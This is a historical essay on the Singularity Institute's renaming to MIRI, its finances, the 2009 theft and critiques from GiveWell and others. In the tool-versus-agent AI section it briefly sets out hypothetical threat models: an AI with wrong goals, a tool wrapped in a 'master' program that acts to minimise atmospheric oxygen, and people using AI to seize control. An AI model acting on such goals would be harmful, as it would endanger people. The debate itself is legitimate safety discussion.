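The Singularity Institute told supporters in its December newsletter that it would change its name "to reduce brand confusion". But the press release from the buyer, Singularity University, listed "the Singularity Institute brand, including the singularity.org domain" among the things the university would acquire. Wikipedia's article on MIRI also states that the institute sold its name and web domain along with the Summit. The institute's explanation was probably true, because people did confuse the two organisations,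 but it gave supporters the impression that the change was a courtesy to the buyer, when the name was part of the sale. The institute had launched its long-delayed new website at singularity.org only that summer.

Neither side published a price. Tax data collected by ProPublica show income from asset sales of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, after none in 2010 or 2011. If all of it came from Singularity University, the deal was worth about $698,000. But the summary doesn't itemise these amounts, and some of the total could have come from other assets, such as donated shares. Given the timing, a good part of the 2012 figure probably came from the Summit, but the data don't allow a more exact estimate.

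The institute gave up a regular income in exchange. Its revenue from programme services, a category that would normally include conference tickets, fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013. It also no longer had to pay for a conference, so it lost less overall than the drop in revenue. Amy Willey, who had organised the last three Summits, moved to Michigan and left the staff.

Most of the sale money went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". The institute said this in the winter appeal and in the December and January newsletters, each time adding that the fund did not pay for daily operations. It was asking for donations just after selling its most valuable property, so it had an obvious reason to stress the point.

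### Choosing "MIRI"

On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, MIRI, on its blog. It said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale and had chosen the name after "much discussion and market research". It admitted that any new name would feel strange to supporters for a while.

The post addresses the possible complaint that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" doesn't describe the organisation's work in any detail. According to the market research, this was an advantage. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities can change while its name stays the same. The post doesn't mention how many people the institute asked or which other names it tested.

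It gives five examples of institutions with general names. The Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study fit well, since neither name reveals a subject. The other three, at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT, have intelligent systems or AI in their names, so they better support choosing a name that plainly describes the field, as the institute did. The old name contained a prediction about the future, and a mathematician might reasonably have hesitated to put that on a CV.

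The institute also liked that "MIRI" was easy to spell and pronounce, and thought the name suited its growing emphasis on technical research. It planned to stay at singularity.org a little longer and open a new site at intelligence.org before 5 March. It had tried and failed to get miri.org.

Readers mostly approved of the change. Several had always found the old name clunky, and some thought the word "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific or reminded people of Kurzweil. One reported that almost everyone who didn't know both organisations well, including nearly every journalist, confused the institute with Singularity University, which supports the institute's stated reason for the change. A few were nostalgic, and one pointed out that the same people would be doing the same things under either name.

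Another reader searched for the new name and found "Miri", an episode of *Star Trek* whose plot the institute apparently hadn't known. In it, a disaster has killed all the adults on an Earth-like planet. The surviving children think they are safe, and the crew have to persuade them that the danger is real.

### From movement-building to research

Muehlhauser explained the wider change in the December newsletter. He wrote that for twelve years the institute had "largely focused on movement-building" through the Summit, Less Wrong and other programmes. He said it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford them, and could declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

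This account simplifies the institute's history. Its founders had set out to build an AI themselves, the first Summit came six years later, and Less Wrong began in 2009. Muehlhauser also cited more than thirty research papers as proof that the institute hadn't neglected research, but the institute itself had earlier counted only five peer-reviewed papers published by the end of 2011.

The first sign of the new direction came in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week working on a Friendly AI problem at the institute's Berkeley headquarters. The institute mainly wanted to learn how large a research team should be and whether such problems were tractable. It had thought a significant result unlikely in a week.

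The participants believed they had found one, and in 2013 released it as a draft paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The draft showed that a language can come very close to doing so if it assigns probabilities to its sentences and describes those probabilities with a tiny margin of error. The institute cared about this because a self-improving AI would have to reason about its own reasoning.

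The plans announced with the winter appeal combined research with work closer to the outreach the institute said it was leaving behind. The institute intended to recruit "top-level math talent" for a Friendly AI team and publish several papers, including a short technical introduction to timeless decision theory. It also planned to turn Yudkowsky's old blog posts and his debate with the economist Robin Hanson into ebooks. Its strategy for 2013 moved further towards research, with more workshops and less public outreach.

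Technical research remained MIRI's main activity for about a decade. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would come first, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI's goals safe for people) before someone built a dangerously capable system. It set up a team to study technical questions in AI governance. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

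## What tax filings, evaluators and critics show

In the spring of 2011, Less Wrong reader Brandon Reinhart was deciding whether to donate to the Singularity Institute for the first time. He put the figures from its 2002 to 2009 tax returns in a spreadsheet and published his findings as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He had wrongly expected the institute to lose money, rely on many small donations, run its Summit at a loss and pay Yudkowsky about $70,000 a year.

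Reinhart decided to donate after doing his analysis, which anyone could check against the tax returns. A year later he was one of the four backers of the summer 2012 matching challenge. In an earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, he had reported that Yudkowsky received $83,934 on top of his salary for finishing the Sequences, his series of essays on rationality. Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his salary, and Reinhart found that his own figures had counted some money twice.

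### Income, spending and pay

The institute ran a surplus every year except 2008, when it seems to have spent some of its 2007 surplus. Most of its money came from Peter Thiel and a few other large donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Reinhart thought the institute should save enough to cover a year's spending, which it had not yet done.

The figures for the next four years come from ProPublica.

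| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Officers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | $201,200 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | $293,547 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | $239,592 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | $221,132 |

These totals are large enough for the institute's fundraising claims to be true. In 2011, for instance, it took in $664,211 in donations, well above the $250,000 it reported from that summer's challenge. But donations had been higher in 2010, at $756,002, a decline that is hard to see from the institute's repeated notices of successful fundraising. The institute didn't have a full year's spending in reserve until the end of 2013, after it had sold the Summit and cut its costs.

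Reinhart praised the institute for paying its officers less while it did more. But their pay then rose by 46% in 2011, although the number of paid officers may also have changed. Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 is listed as $95,550. He explained that the payroll company had counted a month of his 2010 salary in 2009, and that his real salary had been roughly constant since 2008. Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer.

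The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, which the institute spread over several parts of its tax return. According to Reinhart, the conference first made a surplus in 2010. This casts more doubt on that year's claim that almost all of the ticket price would support research. The institute's entire programme income in 2010 was $158,891, before subtracting the cost of the conference.

Reinhart also judged that the institute achieved more in 2009 than in 2008 and spent less. In 2009 it held a larger Summit, started the Visiting Fellows programme and launched Less Wrong. The comparison is a little generous, because he seems to have treated a large theft that year as a separate loss rather than as spending. His list of activities helps fill the blog's gap for 2008, when the institute held a Summit in San Jose, expanded a series of interviews and began taking summer interns.

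The returns also help date the institute's retreat from building an AI itself. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the purpose the institute stated to the tax authority each year. Until 2006 this was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 it was to develop safe general AI and support other researchers, and in 2010 it changed to developing "the theory and particulars" of such a system. The institute kept that wording for 2011 and 2012, even though it had already published a broader mission in its Strategic Plan of August 2011.

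### The 2009 theft

In its tax return for 2009, the institute reported a theft of $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Judging from its 2010 figures, the institute had roughly $170,000 left at the end of 2009, so the theft took about two-fifths of what it would otherwise have had.

Accounts differ on who was responsible for the theft. A reader of Reinhart's draft quoted the tax return as attributing it to "a contractor", and another commenter understood that only one contractor had access to the money. Timelines repeats the wording about a contractor but elsewhere attributes the theft to two former employees. The return is the better evidence, since the institute wrote it soon after the event and had to answer for it to the tax authority. But more than one person may have been involved, because an early crime report, which put the loss at only $51,000, mentioned a conspiracy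 charge, and a conspiracy normally takes at least two people.

Amy Willey, then an intern, uncovered the theft in November 2009. The institute hired her as chief compliance officer the next month, partly because of this discovery. In December, Michael Vassar told at least some supporters by email that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it, and that the legal case limited what he could say. None of the blog's surviving posts from the period announces the theft. One reader remembered Muehlhauser saying in his Q&A two years later that the case was due for trial, so the blog may have mentioned it in passing.

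A board member commenting on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, from July 2012, explained why the institute had reported the theft. The board knew that donors might punish it, but it didn't want secrets that someone could expose, felt it owed donors honesty, and had read that embezzlers often move from charity to charity because their victims keep quiet.

The institute tightened its controls after the theft. By the spring of 2011 board members could monitor its accounts online, and they reviewed transactions every month. Muehlhauser admitted in 2012 that no outside accountant had yet audited the books. He was hiring a bookkeeper to prepare them for an audit, and said the institute needed donations to pay for the work. Another commenter pointed out that the institute had recently passed an audit by the tax authority.

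### GiveWell's early doubts

GiveWell first gave its view of the institute in June 2010, in a blog post by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

In the comments, Karnofsky compared donating to the institute with "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. He said he would gladly pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. In the institute's case, he said, he had no real sense of the odds, only a feeling that his brain couldn't assign a low enough probability to a vague story.

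Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, answered that people can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it is above some low threshold. He found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could reduce existential risk by one in a billion, though he admitted he couldn't show it. Beckstead was right that an uncertain probability needn't be tiny, but his argument supports work on existential risk in general, while Karnofsky's doubts were about the Singularity Institute in particular.

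In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff and got the impression that it had no use for more money. The institute had finished one fundraising drive weeks earlier and would open another in July. In January 2012 he wrote that its representatives had since implied that they had a use for more money, but had shown no interest in explaining it to him.

Jaan Tallinn, who had backed the drive that ended in January, spoke to Karnofsky in May. According to Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of their call and emails, Tallinn also thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing. He said he knew little about its research output and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place.

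### The case against Friendly AI

Karnofsky (2012) set out his full objections on 11 May, beginning with the institute's goal. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built a vastly intelligent AI, wrote a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He thought the programmers might have chosen bad values or expressed good ones badly, and that even an AI with the right goals might misunderstand the world. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, so it mostly reflects his distrust of complex plans that nobody could test first.

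Muehlhauser replied that this objection depended on Karnofsky's next one. That seems right, because poor odds count against Friendly AI only if some other approach has better odds.

Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool instead of an agent. An agent calculates which action would best achieve a goal and then takes it, while a tool makes the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the driver the best one, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky argued that nearly all software could work this way, so general AI probably could too, and people could then use it to help solve the problem of Friendly AI. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

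Karnofsky had presented an early version of the argument to Tallinn the year before. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered it, but objected that someone could attach a simple "master" program that kept asking the tool what to do and carried out the answers. His example was a program that asks what data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world.

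Yudkowsky first answered in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that a powerful AI with the wrong mathematics behind it goes wrong in much the same way whatever its makers call it, and that the right mathematics isn't much easier to find for a tool. He conceded that tools might be somewhat safer. His longer *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* dealt only with the tool AI objection. A systems administrator wrote in the comments that whenever one of his programs reliably gave good answers, he let it act on them to save himself work.

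Tallinn and the administrator had the more convincing reply. Karnofsky gave good reasons to think an AI could be limited to advice, but much weaker ones for thinking people would keep it that way. He had a stronger case when he complained that the institute hadn't dealt with such an obvious idea before he raised it.

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario required too many separate things to happen. He argued that more specialised software might first change the world so much that any existing theory of Friendliness became useless. He had told Tallinn that the institute's work was a bit like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so even badly timed research was better than none. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, worried that the ideas of "friendly"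 and "unfriendly" AI might not apply at all to what happened.

Muehlhauser answered that a Friendly AI team would not commit to one design, and that part of its job would be to work out which research was likely to remain relevant. This made the project more flexible but harder for donors to judge, since almost anything the team learned could count as useful expertise.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

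Ben Goertzel had argued against the institute from a different position in October 2010. He had been its director of research while it supported his OpenCog project, and he was still an adviser. He also had a personal stake, because people influenced by the institute had been telling him his work could kill everyone.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel tried to reconstruct the case for this belief, since he had never found it clearly written down. As he reconstructed it, the argument was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and that human values are so fragile that an AI with a rough copy of them could soon stop respecting them. An AI of a certain ability would also be fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and the result would probably be fatal unless someone had proved the design Friendly.

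Goertzel found only the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust, since they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He accepted that rapid self-improvement was possible, but expected it only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He doubted that anyone could prove a real AI safe, because the proof would depend on current physics and on a precise definition of "Friendliness" that nobody had. He preferred to build simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, and study how they behaved before deciding what to do. One option would be an "AGI Nanny" that watched over humanity and stopped dangerous technologies.

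Two later exchanges come close to answering Goertzel. Tallinn told Karnofsky that rapid self-improvement would be impossible to correct or reverse, which is a reason not to rely on learning by experiment. Muehlhauser wrote that a Nanny AI might be as hard to build safely as Friendly AI itself. Both are fair challenges to Goertzel's plan, but neither is the argument he had asked for, that disaster was likely and not merely possible.

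Karnofsky made the same complaint about missing arguments. Muehlhauser partly conceded it, agreeing that Karnofsky's objections were either correct or had not been answered "in clear argumentative writing". The early blog essays on intelligence and the Singularity had evidently not convinced two critics who took the subject seriously.

### Objections to the organisation

Karnofsky was harsher about the institute itself. A supporter reposted this part in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* for separate discussion. He called the theft "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls" and said he had seen no satisfactory public account of it. He also wrote that the institute's best-known supporters, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its views on AI, and that its staff appeared to spend most of their time on Less Wrong posts and rationality training, and relatively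 little on AI theory.

He also saw no evidence that the institute's people were unusually rational. He enjoyed the Sequences, but compared them to good essays about basketball, which don't prove that the writer can play. He wanted the institute to test itself by achieving something outsiders could recognise, perhaps a commercial product. He had suggested this to Tallinn, who said it was like demanding that the cure for a terminal disease have some other use.

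Karnofsky welcomed the Strategic Plan and the monthly reports as steps towards transparency. But he couldn't find clear measures of success in them, only basic tasks such as designing a website and vague aims such as publishing more papers. This criticism is fair. He also liked the new leadership and expected some improvement.

Muehlhauser largely accepted the criticism of the institute's past. When he became executive director and phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody at the institute had ever asked them for advice. He solved nearly every problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had already solved it, and doing what they said.

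Yudkowsky suggested that the improvements had depended on more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed and listed changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant that donations kept the organisation going long enough to find Muehlhauser. He said he had known he couldn't run it himself, and the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. A commenter who had worked with the Wikimedia Foundation said many young charities take years to become professional, so the institute's slow start may not have been unusual.

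Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the institute sent him 13,940. He thanked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky for the replies but still thought that the broader the institute's mission was, the more impressive its team needed to be.

### Later judgements

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research at that time. In explaining the grant, it said the Singularity Institute had spent several years mainly explaining the problems of AI safety, by writing for the public, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting the Summit. This matches Muehlhauser's account, and both simplify the period in the same way.

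Open Philanthropy credited the institute with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001 and with giving CFAR and SPARC substantial early support. But it thought MIRI had often communicated in odd and undiplomatic ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. The institute would have found such harm hard to notice, and even harder to include in a monthly report.

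Some of the evaluators had dealt with the institute before. Beckstead led the investigation, and the technical advisers included Amodei and Paul Christiano, a former research associate of the institute. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of them about MIRI's work.

By the time the blog Astral Codex Ten published *Practically a Book Review*, AI safety had grown from the hobby of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable field with teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Yudkowsky was one of those early enthusiasts, but that doesn't prove his institute caused the growth. Its influence is clearer in the case of Tallinn, who told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and who later became one of its main donors.
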